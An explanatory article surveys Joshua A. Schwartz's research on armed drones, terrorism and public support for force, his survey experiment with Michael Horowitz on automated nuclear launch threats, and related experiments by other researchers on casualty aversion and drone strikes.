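# Joshua A. Schwartz's research on drones, automated weapons and public support for force

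## What has Joshua Schwartz studied about drones and public opinion?

Joshua A. Schwartz is a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies military technology, public opinion and the use of force. He trained at the University of Pennsylvania, held fellowships at Harvard and MIT, and often writes with Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at Pennsylvania. His work bears on a long-running debate about whether using armed drones, which put no pilot at risk, makes the public object less to strikes and makes crises more dangerous.

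A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Its operators usually fly it remotely, so an enemy who shoots it down destroys a machine and kills nobody. A crewed aircraft carries its pilot within reach of the enemy's defences. Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*, put the number of American drone strikes on suspected terrorists since September 2001 at more than 14,000. (Matthew Fuhrmann, of Texas A&M University, is another regular co-author.)

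### Why an empty cockpit might matter

Much of the argument rests on casualty aversion, the tendency to support a military action less when more of one's own forces may die. A leader who expects that reaction has a reason to hold back. Critics of drones worry that leaders lose less public support for using force when no pilot can die, and so will order strikes they would otherwise have avoided. Walsh and Schulzke (2015) asked in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* whether reducing the cost of conflict encourages war. In a later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, they observed that such fears had rested largely on anecdotes, a few polls and theoretical speculation.

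This reasoning could fail at several points. An air campaign against militants who have no air defences may put so few pilots in danger that removing them changes little. People may also object to a strike because it kills civilians or breaks the law, and neither objection depends on whether the pilot is in the aircraft. And a leader may not care much what the public thinks.

In *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) asked whether countries would be more willing to put a drone in harm's way, whether other countries would be more willing to shoot it down, and whether such incidents would then escalate, leading to more intense or wider use of force during a crisis. If drones doubled the number of aerial confrontations but halved the chance that any one of them escalated, the expected number of escalations would stay the same. So evidence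 that people react calmly to the loss of a drone would not, by itself, show that drones reduce escalation overall. One would also need to know how many more drones governments send.

### How a survey experiment works

Ordinary polls are of limited use here. CNAS (2016) pointed out that pollsters had repeatedly asked Americans whether they approved of drone strikes without comparing drones with the other options decision makers had. Someone who approves of a drone strike may approve of any strike on the same target. Pollsters also rarely asked people for their reasons.

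A survey experiment provides the missing comparison by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a scenario. For example, everyone might read that the president has ordered an attack on a militant camp. Half read that a drone carried it out, and the other half read that a crewed aircraft did. The rest of the wording, including the target and the expected civilian deaths, stays the same. Everyone then answers the same question about whether they support the strike.

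Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in party, age, attitude to war and anything else the researcher didn't think to measure. The difference in average answers caused by changing that one feature is the treatment effect:

treatment effect = average support in the drone group − average support in the crewed group

In an invented example, 1,000 people read each version, and 56% support the drone strike while 50% support the crewed one. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points. Because samples vary by chance, the 95% confidence interval for groups of this size runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. The drone therefore probably raised support, but the increase could be trivial or large.

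Comparing drones with crewed aircraft alone can show which leaves a leader with more support, but not how much support the leader loses by using either. To measure that loss, a researcher needs a third group, whose scenario has the leader staying out. The loss from a drone strike is then support for the leader who stays out minus support for the leader who sends the drone. If the strike is popular, this number may be negative.

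Many researchers preregister their experiments by filing a public, dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collect any data. This makes it harder to try twenty comparisons and publish only the one that worked. Preregistration doesn't fix a badly written scenario or guarantee that a journal will publish a null result, though journals sometimes do. In September 2025, Schwartz (2025) recommended an article he co-authored on fossil fuel divestment and public opinion as an example of a published paper that found no effect.

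Responses depend heavily on how the scenario is worded. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a Duck of Minerva blog post about weapons that can select and attack targets without a further human decision, reported that public support rose when the scenario presented the weapons as more necessary. It concluded that opposition depends on context. Respondents also fill in what the scenario leaves out. If they are told only that the military used a drone, they may assume that the strike was more precise, or that the operation was smaller or secret. Unless the researcher specifies these details in the text, the treatment effect combines the effects of those assumptions with the effect of the pilot's safety.

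Even a well-designed survey experiment measures how people respond to an imaginary event, usually within minutes of reading about it. In a real crisis, people hear party leaders argue, see pictures of the damage and change their minds over weeks. Officials decide whether to escalate, often with secret information and little time, and a sample of the public doesn't represent them very well. Survey experiments are therefore good evidence about which features of a strike move opinion, but much weaker evidence about what a government will do.

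### Schwartz's experiments and opinion research

In a 2023 interview with Carnegie Mellon University, Schwartz sorted his work into three "buckets": the spread of military technology, public opinion on the use of force, and the conditions under which force works. His examples for public opinion were chemical and nuclear weapons. He mentioned drones in the other two buckets, as a technology that spreads and as a tool against terrorism.

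His best-known early opinion study, with Christopher W. Blair, concerns threats by women leaders. On his CV, Schwartz (2020) lists it as a 2020 article in *International Organization* and as the winner of a 2019 competition run by Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a programme that fields survey experiments for academics. Schwartz told Carnegie Mellon University that the American public punishes a woman who makes a threat and then backs down more severely than a man who does the same. The study is about audience costs, the support a leader loses by failing to follow through on a threat. Audience costs are closely related to the political cost of using force, but they penalise restraint instead.

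Schwartz's later projects cover a wide range of topics. Schwartz and Dominic Tierney have used experiments and data on past disputes between states to argue that governments of the same political leaning are less likely to fight each other. Garrity and Schwartz (2026), in *Gender Apartheid and U.S. Public Opinion*, suggest that Americans may respond more to hearing that the Taliban's treatment of women violates international law than to the word "apartheid". That article, which Schwartz wrote as a guest author for the website Just Security, is not about drones. His experiment with Horowitz on threats to automate the launch of nuclear weapons is more closely related to them.

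No experiment comparing drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft appears on Schwartz's 2020 CV, in the 2023 interview or among the papers he publicised on Bluesky in 2025. These sources leave gaps, so such an experiment could still exist.

His book project touches on casualties. Schwartz told Carnegie Mellon University that backing down can sometimes help a country's reputation for standing firm, because a long fight makes the country weary of war and other states notice. His example was Vietnam, where concern for reputation kept the United States fighting while thousands of its soldiers died. If he is right, drones might slow that weariness by sparing a country's own soldiers, which might let it fight longer. Schwartz didn't extend his argument to drones in the interview.

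### Which states get armed drones

Schwartz's drone research is observational. He and his co-authors could not control who received a drone, so they looked for patterns in what states did.

"Who's Prone to Drone?", which Schwartz wrote with Horowitz and Fuhrmann, examines how armed drones have spread around the world over time. Such studies track countries year by year to find which characteristics are associated with a greater chance of acquiring the technology. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) also wrote for a general audience in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, which reported that many governments had already used armed drones. Iraq had used them against the Islamic State, Nigeria against Boko Haram, and Turkey against the Kurdistan Workers' Party within its own borders. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had carried out deadly drone strikes in Yemen and Libya.

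This shows the limits of applying American survey findings to other countries, though it doesn't measure public opinion. Walsh and Schulzke's book concerns Americans' support for the use of force. The rulers of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates don't face a national electorate, so any restraint that casualty aversion places on an American president may work quite differently there, if it works at all.

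### Do armed drones reduce terrorism?

*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2022), the largest of the drone studies, addresses a disagreement over whether armed drones work against terrorism. Optimists hold that the weapons make a country less vulnerable to terrorism, while pessimists hold that they provoke more of it. Earlier researchers had looked almost exclusively at the short-term effect of the American campaign in Pakistan, which is narrow evidence for a general claim in either direction.

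Schwartz and colleagues widened the evidence to all eighteen countries that had armed drones, over the years 2001 to 2019. They looked at two events separately, obtaining armed drones and conducting strikes with them, and estimated how each changed the amount of terrorism the country experienced. Among their methods was a regression with two-way fixed effects, which in its simplest form looks like this:

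terrorism in country *i* in year *t* = *a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *d* × (armed drones in country *i* in year *t*) + error

The term *a*ᵢ accounts for anything constant about a country, such as its geography or a long-standing insurgency, and *b*ₜ accounts for anything that affects every country in the same year, such as a worldwide surge in jihadist violence. *d* then measures the remaining change associated with having drones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that attacks in a country fall from 100 a year to 70 after it obtains drones, while attacks in a comparison country without them fall from 50 to 40. The drop is 30 in the first country and 10 in the second, so the estimated effect of drones is a reduction of 20 attacks a year.

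Schwartz and colleagues found that armed drone programmes were associated with statistically significant reductions in terrorism. This means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce the pattern, not that the reductions were large. They concluded only that drones can be effective against terrorism "in some cases". Writing in a newspaper, Schwartz and Fuhrmann went a little further and called armed drones an apparently effective counterterrorism tool, as MIT News noted, but they acknowledged that the decision whether to use them at all "remains a difficult one".

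Fixed effects remove stable differences between countries, but the result could still reflect other things that changed when the drones arrived. Iraq, for example, used armed drones against the Islamic State while its own ground forces and an American-led coalition were attacking the same group, so a fall in terrorism after that campaign could owe little to Iraqi drones. If governments buy drones when terrorism is at its worst, some decline would probably follow anyway. Two-way fixed effects are also known to be unreliable when countries adopt something in different years and its effect varies among them, because early adopters are then a poor comparison for late ones. The three researchers used several estimation strategies, which helps with this last problem more than with the others.

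Other evidence suggests the opposite, that killing terrorist leaders with drones could increase terrorism. Martin's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism* summarises research by Anouk Rigterink of Durham University on drone strikes and leaders' control within terrorist organisations. Both findings can be true, because killing a leader may loosen control over violent subordinates while a drone programme as a whole, with its surveillance and its strikes on fighters and camps, still reduces terrorism. An average over eighteen countries would hide this variation.

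The study matters for public opinion research mainly as a warning about experimental design. People may support drone strikes because they think drones work, and that support would look like casualty aversion if researchers didn't tell both groups that the strike was equally likely to succeed.

### His recent commentary

Since 2025 Schwartz has also written and spoken about cheap drones. In June 2025 Ukraine launched Operation Spider's Web, a surprise attack on Russian airbases with drones it had smuggled into Russia. He discussed the attack on *Cheap and deadly*, an episode of the Canadian news podcast Front Burner. A month later he, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025) in *Foreign Affairs*. According to CSET's notice, the article treats the Ukrainian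 and Israeli operations as a turning point that shows the growing power of cheap, AI-enabled systems against traditional platforms.

In a passage that Schwartz shared, they warned that if the Pentagon doesn't adapt, "it will lose the ability to deter adversaries' aggression before it occurs". According to AllMind AI's automated summary of the article, *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield*, they recommended a "high-low mix" of many inexpensive, accurate drones and costly systems such as the B-2 bomber, which they still considered essential for missions that need very heavy payloads. According to the same summary, they thought the $500 million that the Pentagon put into cheap drones through its Replicator programme was about a tenth of what was needed.

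This commentary is about procurement and deterrence, and it doesn't address what voters think of such weapons. It also makes the terrorism study somewhat dated, because that study's data stop in 2019 and mostly describe an older kind of drone. In *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn call the high-volume use of low-cost, increasingly autonomous and accurate systems "precise mass", and they stress that these systems are not the drones people remember from the war on terrorism.

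Schwartz doesn't seem to think long-range strikes decide wars, whatever weapon is used. In a September 2025 newspaper column, he argued that Ukraine could win without attacking Russian territory, because weak states have historically beaten strong ones by outlasting them.

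## What did Schwartz and Horowitz find about automated nuclear threats?

A state that cannot outlast its enemy may try to frighten it into giving way. Nuclear weapons can do more damage than any country could bear, but a threat to use them must be credible, meaning that the enemy thinks it likely enough to be carried out. In *Delegating Destruction*, a research note in the journal *International Organization*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked whether a nuclear threat is more credible when a computer, rather than a leader, would order the launch. They put the question to two samples of the British public and a group of Members of Parliament (MPs).

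### How tied hands could make a threat believable

If Russia seized a small neighbour and threatened a nuclear strike to keep NATO out, NATO would have reason to doubt the threat. If NATO intervened anyway, Russia's leader would have to either accept a setback or fire at countries that can destroy Russia in return. Firing would be far worse for Russia, so a sensible leader would hold back, and NATO governments can work this out beforehand. Matthew Fuhrmann, who is also Schwartz's co-author on drones, and Todd Sechser concluded from statistics and case studies that nuclear weapons are of little use except for self-defence.

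The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a leader who can't credibly threaten to cause a catastrophe deliberately can still create a risk of one. In *Out of the Loop*, the preprint of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) retell his example of two mountaineers roped together. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, because both would die. But if one steps closer to the edge, a slip becomes more likely, and the other may give in.

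The game of chicken has the same structure. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses, though each would rather swerve than crash. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Political scientists call this "tying hands", which means gaining an advantage by giving up the freedom to back down. It fails if the other driver doesn't notice or has also thrown out their wheel.

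Leaders can partly commit themselves to a nuclear threat by making it in public, putting missiles on hair-trigger alert, or allowing junior commanders to launch. In each case a person still has to decide to fire, and may choose not to. An automated nuclear launch system would launch when its sensors detected a given event, with little or no human control at that point. Unless its programmers designed it to weigh the consequences, it would fire however ruinous the result. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expected people on the threatened side to think a strike more likely and to be more willing to back down. They acknowledged that someone would still have to design the system and switch it on, and might be able to override it.

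Some invented numbers show how little credibility a nuclear threat may need. Say that yielding would cost the target 20 units of whatever it values, and that a nuclear strike would cost it 1,000. If the target resists and puts the chance of a strike at *p*, its expected loss is *p* × 1,000. It does better to yield when

*p* × 1,000 > 20, that is, when *p* > 0.02

So the target should yield once it thinks the chance of a strike is above 2%. If it sees a 1% chance, the threat fails, but if automation raises that estimate to 3%, the threat succeeds. This calculation leaves out a lot, including the other losses from fighting and the likelihood that a sender who wins once will make another demand.

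### The Soviet system as a precedent

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a related system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, Perimeter, once active, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and then found no working link to the Soviet leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes disagreement over how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

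Perimeter is weak evidence that automation helps a country to coerce others. It left the final decision to a human, and its purpose was to guarantee retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership. It was also secret, and a secret system can't frighten an adversary who doesn't know about it, though it may reassure the leaders who own it. In a KPBS interview (2009), the host said that few people had known until recently that the Soviets built it in 1984. Specialists had published articles about it since the early 1990s, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, but when a journalist described it to the former CIA director James Woolsey, he replied that he hoped the Soviets "were more sensible than that".

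The idea that automation makes a threat more convincing is older than Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the title character explains that a doomsday machine frightens an enemy because it fires automatically and nobody can stop it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) suggested that states might automate nuclear launch, or merely threaten to, because they believed it would give them a coercive advantage. There is no historical record to check this against, so Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments.

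### The scenario and the three samples

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because a threat of all-out attack might have seemed unbelievable in any version of the scenario.

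Putin would make the final decision in the non-automated version. In the automated version, a computer would make it, and Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. This trigger is much looser than Perimeter's, which required both a nuclear explosion and a loss of communication with Moscow. Both versions stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated one added that the system was on.

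The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 British respondents from the online platform Prolific, with about 400 reading each version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. The researchers removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision from the second survey, because a real system might well include an override. They expected the softer wording to make an effect harder to find. In October 2024, the polling company YouGov surveyed 117 MPs using the softer wording. Because so few MPs were available, each read both versions in random order, which gives more precise estimates than splitting them into two groups.

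The two most important questions measured the threat's credibility and effectiveness. For credibility, the researchers asked respondents to estimate the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line. For effectiveness, they asked respondents to rate on a seven-point scale their support for the UK joining other NATO forces in crossing it. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO didn't cross the line. The public samples also answered questions about military spending, nuclear disarmament and how threatening Russia seemed.

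Everyone in these samples was on the threatened side. Their answers show how that side reacts, and perhaps how easily a British government could back down without angering voters. They don't show how much support Putin would lose at home by making such a threat, automating it or fighting the war that might follow, which would require a survey of Russians. The study therefore doesn't measure how much public support a leader loses by using force.

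### What automation changed

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental strike | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

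The effect on credibility was clear among the public. In the 2023 survey, the p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if automation made no difference, was below .001, so the 95% confidence interval lies somewhere within about 5 to 20 points. The effect persisted in 2024 under the softer wording. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, gives a figure of over 13 points from more than 1,000 British citizens, presumably from the 2024 survey.

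The automated threat had a less consistent effect on the public's willingness to back down. In 2023, 20% of respondents who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version, and the difference across the whole scale was significant at the .05 level. In 2024, the difference was in the same direction but wasn't significant. Even in 2023, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing the line.

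That level of support is hard to reconcile with the 2% threshold. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear strike at around 39%, which on the invented numbers means an expected loss of 390 from resisting, nearly twenty times the loss from yielding. Anyone who gave that figure and still wanted to fight must have thought abandoning a NATO ally would do enormous harm, or else didn't mean the percentage as a real forecast. Schwartz and Horowitz think the alliance commitment and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing both contributed.

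Automation had no significant effect in 2023 on how threatening Russia seemed or on support for military spending or disarmament, although the researchers had predicted effects on all three. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people, so automation could do little to change their answers.

The preprint compares explicit threats with a vaguer warning, which appears in the journal version only in a footnote and the appendix. All respondents first read this warning, in which Putin told NATO to keep its missiles and aircraft away but didn't mention nuclear use. In the 2023 survey, 35% thought a nuclear strike more likely than not after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also made respondents see Russia as more threatening, and made them more supportive of military spending and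 less supportive of disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders are often reluctant to make explicit threats, so the realistic alternative to an automated threat may be a vague one. Compared with a vague threat, an automated threat has greater drawbacks for the sender than the journal's main comparison suggests.

### The puzzle in the MPs' answers

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but they thought a strike was about equally likely in both cases. Their average estimates were 38.5% for the human-controlled threat and 39.1% for the automated one. The theory predicts this drop in support, but it attributes the drop to automation making the threat more credible, which these estimates don't support.

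Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, neither of which the experiment tested. The first is that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. In the simple calculation above, the expected loss depends on the 39% estimate and not on how sure MPs are of it, so this explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty itself, as many people do. The second is that MPs may have thought they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system.

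Chance could also account for some of the nine-point shift, which is a net change of about ten of the 117 MPs. The p-value is about .02 in the journal version, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17 points, but about .01 in the preprint. Switching from a one-sided to a two-sided test would double the p-value, and the note under the preprint's table describes the tests as checking whether differences are "greater than 0". If that explains the difference, the MPs' shift on the full seven-point scale (0.18 points, with a preprint p-value of about .04) would have a two-sided p-value of about .08, above the usual threshold of .05.

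The size of the effect also depends on the measure of support. When Schwartz and Horowitz divided the MPs into those who supported crossing the line and those who didn't, support was 13.3 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the vague one, and automation seems to explain about nine of those points. On the seven-point scale, the gap was 0.56 points. Automation explains about a third of that gap, and most of the rest came from hearing an explicit nuclear threat, whether automated or not.

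The sample resembles the House of Commons in party make-up, with Labour MPs accounting for 67% of the sample and 61% of the House. To justify using public samples, Schwartz and Horowitz cite Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 paired experiments, in which elites and the public nearly always reacted in the same direction. Their own results are a partial exception, because the credibility effect found in both public surveys did not appear among MPs. Few MPs are nuclear experts, and in a real crisis a handful of ministers would decide, using intelligence that a survey can't provide.

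### Would a rival believe that the system was automated?

Foreign governments can't see a launch system's software the way a driver in the game of chicken can see the other driver's steering wheel fly out of the window. Horowitz notes that a system's level of autonomy isn't directly observable, and a state is unlikely to show an enemy its source code. If automation brings an advantage, states also have an incentive to claim it falsely. The experiment avoided this problem by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. If a real government thought the claim only 50% likely to be true, the 12.3-point gain might shrink to about six points.

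Schwartz and Horowitz raise the problem themselves and give several replies. Recent progress in AI makes the claim technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war, or an autocrat known to distrust the army, might seem desperate enough to do it. Public announcements put a leader's reputation at stake, and spies or intercepted messages may reveal whether the system is real. Their main reply is that the target needn't be certain, because a reasonable chance that the system is real may be enough to make it consider backing down. The 2% example supports this last reply in principle. But respondents never read a version in which the claim was in doubt, so the surveys can't show how much of the effect would remain if they had.

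Leaders might not want such a system. Horowitz notes that they generally try to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation, and that militaries like to keep full control of their most destructive weapons. He expects the system to tempt most those states that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not, which is one reason the scenario is about Russia.

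### The risk of launching by mistake

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a malfunction and reported it as one. The system in the scenario would launch based on early-warning sensors, with no officer to judge whether a warning was false. A false report of a conventional missile or an aircraft would be enough to trigger a launch.

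Machine learning might make this worse, because engineers have almost no real data on nuclear war with which to train such a system, and its reasoning may be hard to inspect. Older software can also mislead the people who rely on it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets gave it selective data that mostly confirmed their suspicions, and its biased output contributed to a nuclear scare later in 1983. Hackers are another danger. The preprint cites war games played by military officers, officials and academics, in which many of the players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system did so.

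Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents may help the country making the threat, because a target that worries about a mistaken launch has another reason to back down. This works only if backing down removes the danger. If *q* is the chance of a strike even after the target yields, the condition in the earlier example becomes (*p* − *q*) × 1,000 > 20. In the 2023 survey, automation raised *p* by about 12 percentage points and *q* by about 13, so the gap hardly changed. By that reasoning, automation gave respondents no extra reason to yield unless they expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO had complied.

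Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their results don't justify building such systems. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* they call the effects "meaningful but modest", point out that large shares of MPs and the public didn't change their views, and urge NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch. They recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate, so that fear of a first strike doesn't push them towards automation. They also recommend that NATO rehearse its response to an automated threat, and they favour a binding international ban on automated launch, though they concede verifying compliance might be impossible.

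## Are people readier to support force when none of their own side is at risk?

The British respondents in Schwartz and Horowitz's nuclear study faced a threat against their own country, whereas the main worry about drones concerns the attacking country's public. Researchers other than Schwartz ran the experiments that test this worry.

That worry rests on casualty aversion. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke trace the idea to John Mueller's research on the Korean and Vietnam wars. Mueller found that American support for both wars dropped sharply after the first losses, and that each further drop took more deaths. If the first few deaths reduce support the most, a weapon that cuts expected deaths from a few to none should be very valuable to a leader.

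Other evidence suggests that casualties are less decisive. Support for the American mission in Somalia was already falling before the battle that killed eighteen soldiers, although many people later blamed the battle for the decline. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler concluded that the public cares more about whether a war is justified and likely to succeed than about casualties.

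### Drones, crewed aircraft and paratroopers

For their main test, Walsh and Schulzke wrote a mock news story about al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Each respondent read a randomly assigned version, in which the United States planned to attack the bases with missiles from drones, bombs from crewed aircraft, or paratroopers. The drone version stated that no American personnel would be at risk. The aircraft version suggested that the militants had no weapons that could attack the planes, and the paratrooper version didn't mention danger. Everyone then rated the plan from 1 to 7. The researchers ran the experiment on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and on about 1,200 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

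Support for the drone strike and the crewed air strike did not differ significantly in either sample. Support for sending paratroopers was modestly lower. In the representative sample, after adjusting for age, party and similar traits, the odds of giving the plan the top rating were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. The book describes respondents in the paratrooper group as 28% less likely to give full support, which overstates the gap, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, hypothetically, 40% of the drone group gave the top rating, the odds would be 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. Cutting those odds by 28% gives 0.48, which corresponds to 32% of people, a fall of about 8 percentage points. Without the adjustment, the gap in this sample was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

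In the Mechanical Turk sample, the estimated penalty for using crewed aircraft was a little under half the penalty for using paratroopers. The margin of error was wide enough to include either no penalty or one about as large as the paratroopers', so the result doesn't prove that people see no difference.

But a second experiment had a similar result. Walsh and Schulzke showed people pairs of attack plans whose features varied at random and asked which they preferred, without giving any information about American casualties. People again preferred drones to ground troops, but they did not significantly prefer drones to crewed aircraft. A high risk to civilians or a better chance of success affected their choices more than whether a plan used drones or troops. Asked afterwards, they rated crewed air strikes as markedly more dangerous for American personnel than drone strikes, so they had noticed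 the risk to pilots, but it made little difference to their choices. Walsh and Schulzke think this is because the United States has lost very few pilots for decades, and that it could change in a war against a well-armed state.

In a third experiment, with 3,700 online respondents, they varied both the purpose of the attack and the weapon. Drones were more popular than ground troops for every purpose. The gap was 15 to 20 percentage points when the aim was to stop a genocide, protect oil shipping or save an allied government from rebels, and about half that when the aim was to stop terrorists. Drones were also more popular than crewed aircraft for the oil and rebel missions, but not for the other two. This gives the critics some support, because the wars they fear are mostly optional ones, where sparing soldiers made the most difference. But purpose mattered more than the weapon. Sending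 ground troops against terrorists was more popular than using drones for anything else. Roughly 20% to 40% of respondents opposed the drone strikes even though no American would be in danger.

Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald varied the danger to aircrews directly in CNAS's *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a survey of 2,148 Americans. Respondents could choose drones, crewed aircraft, either or neither. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58% chose drones, compared with 23% when it had none. Respondents preferred crewed aircraft to drones only when civilians were near the target, by 25% to 16%.

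People can prefer a drone to a crewed aircraft without being readier to support a strike. The share who wanted no strike hardly changed with the danger to the crew. Perhaps danger to pilots doesn't put people off using force, or perhaps those who worried about pilots chose the drone instead of opposing the strike. The researchers would have needed a group that couldn't choose a drone to tell which explanation was right. They estimated that a preference for drones might raise approval of air strikes by only 10 to 15 percent.

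### What people infer from the choice of weapon

Respondents also bring their own beliefs about drones to a survey. In the CNAS survey, 60% thought drones were both more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to launch strikes, and half thought drones operated under different rules of engagement. Schneider and Macdonald regard these as misconceptions.

Respondents may also guess why a leader chose a particular weapon. For instance, someone who reads that the president chose drones might infer that the operation will be short.

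Some invented numbers show how this can inflate a treatment effect. Say that 60% of people would support a short operation and 40% a long one, and that the weapon itself makes no difference to anyone. If 70% of those who read about drones assume the operation will be short, but only 40% of those who read about ground troops do, then:

support in the drone group = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

support in the ground troops group = 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48%

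The 6-point effect the researcher finds comes entirely from guesses about how long the operation will last, but the researcher might mistakenly attribute it to casualty aversion.

A researcher could avoid this with a scenario in which the choice of weapon depends only on the weather. Respondents then couldn't infer the leader's intentions from the weapon, so both groups should imagine the same sort of mission. In the example above, if 55% of each group assumed a short operation, support would be 51% in both and the false effect would disappear. However, respondents could still believe that drones are more precise.

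Walsh and Schulzke didn't use this device in their Yemen experiment, but they checked for two of the most obvious inferences. Respondents expected about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths whichever weapon they read about, but more American deaths with paratroopers. That fits casualty aversion, but it doesn't show what respondents assumed about the mission's length or importance.

### Evidence from Italy, Poland and Germany

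If casualty aversion explains the preference for drones, stressing that a drone strike puts nobody on the attacking side at risk should make it more popular. Walsh and Schulzke couldn't test this in their Yemen experiment, because every drone version included that statement. In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) adapted the Yemen story for 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, and included the statement for one group that was told about a drone strike but not for another.

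| Version of the story | Average support (1–7) | Perceived likelihood of own military deaths (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no personnel are at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

People preferred drones to paratroopers by 0.23 points on the seven-point scale, which Alparone and colleagues call a small and potentially negligible effect. The preference came mostly from Poland and, to some extent, from the more representative of two Italian samples. In Germany the difference wasn't significant. The reminder made people think deaths on their own side were less likely, but it didn't significantly raise support. Alparone and colleagues suggest that casualty aversion may be stronger in the United States because of Vietnam and later wars, but they note that testing this would require running the same comparison there.

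The reminder's lack of a clear effect on support is weaker evidence against casualty aversion than it first appears. Between the first two rows of the table, the perceived likelihood of deaths fell by 1.08 points and support rose by 0.23. At that rate, the further fall of 0.53 points after the reminder would raise support by about 0.11. With roughly 1,100 people reading each version, the 95% confidence interval around the observed rise of 0.06 runs from about −0.12 to 0.24, which includes both zero and the 0.11 that casualty aversion would predict. The study does show that any such effect is small in these countries. Reminding people that drone strikes had often killed civilians lowered support by about twice as much as the safest drone version had raised it over paratroopers.

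### Drone strikes before American elections

Survey respondents have nothing at stake, but a president approving strikes before an election does. Alfano, Clarr and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Drones*, examined weekly records of American strikes in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Under Barack Obama, the chance of at least one drone strike in a week was about 35 percentage points higher in the five weeks before a presidential or midterm election; the average over his presidency was 76%. Crewed air strikes showed no such rise, and neither did drone strikes under Donald Trump, who had delegated much of the authority over them to the military.

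Alfano and colleagues also controlled for terrorist attacks, in case militants had become more active in those weeks, and the result held. They then looked at cloud cover, which hinders drone strikes. According to leaked military guidelines, forces had 60 days to carry out a strike once the president approved it. When the weeks before an election were unusually cloudy, more strikes took place in the weeks after it, as one would expect if the White House had approved an unusual number beforehand. Before elections, cloud over some of the target countries was also associated with more strikes in the others.

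This is decent evidence that politics affected the timing of drone strikes under one president. The evidence covers only four elections, though, and the size of the effect shouldn't be taken too literally, since adding 35 points to an average of 76% gives a probability above 100%. The comparison with crewed aircraft is much less certain, because the estimate for crewed strikes, a fall of 3 points, has a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of about 24.

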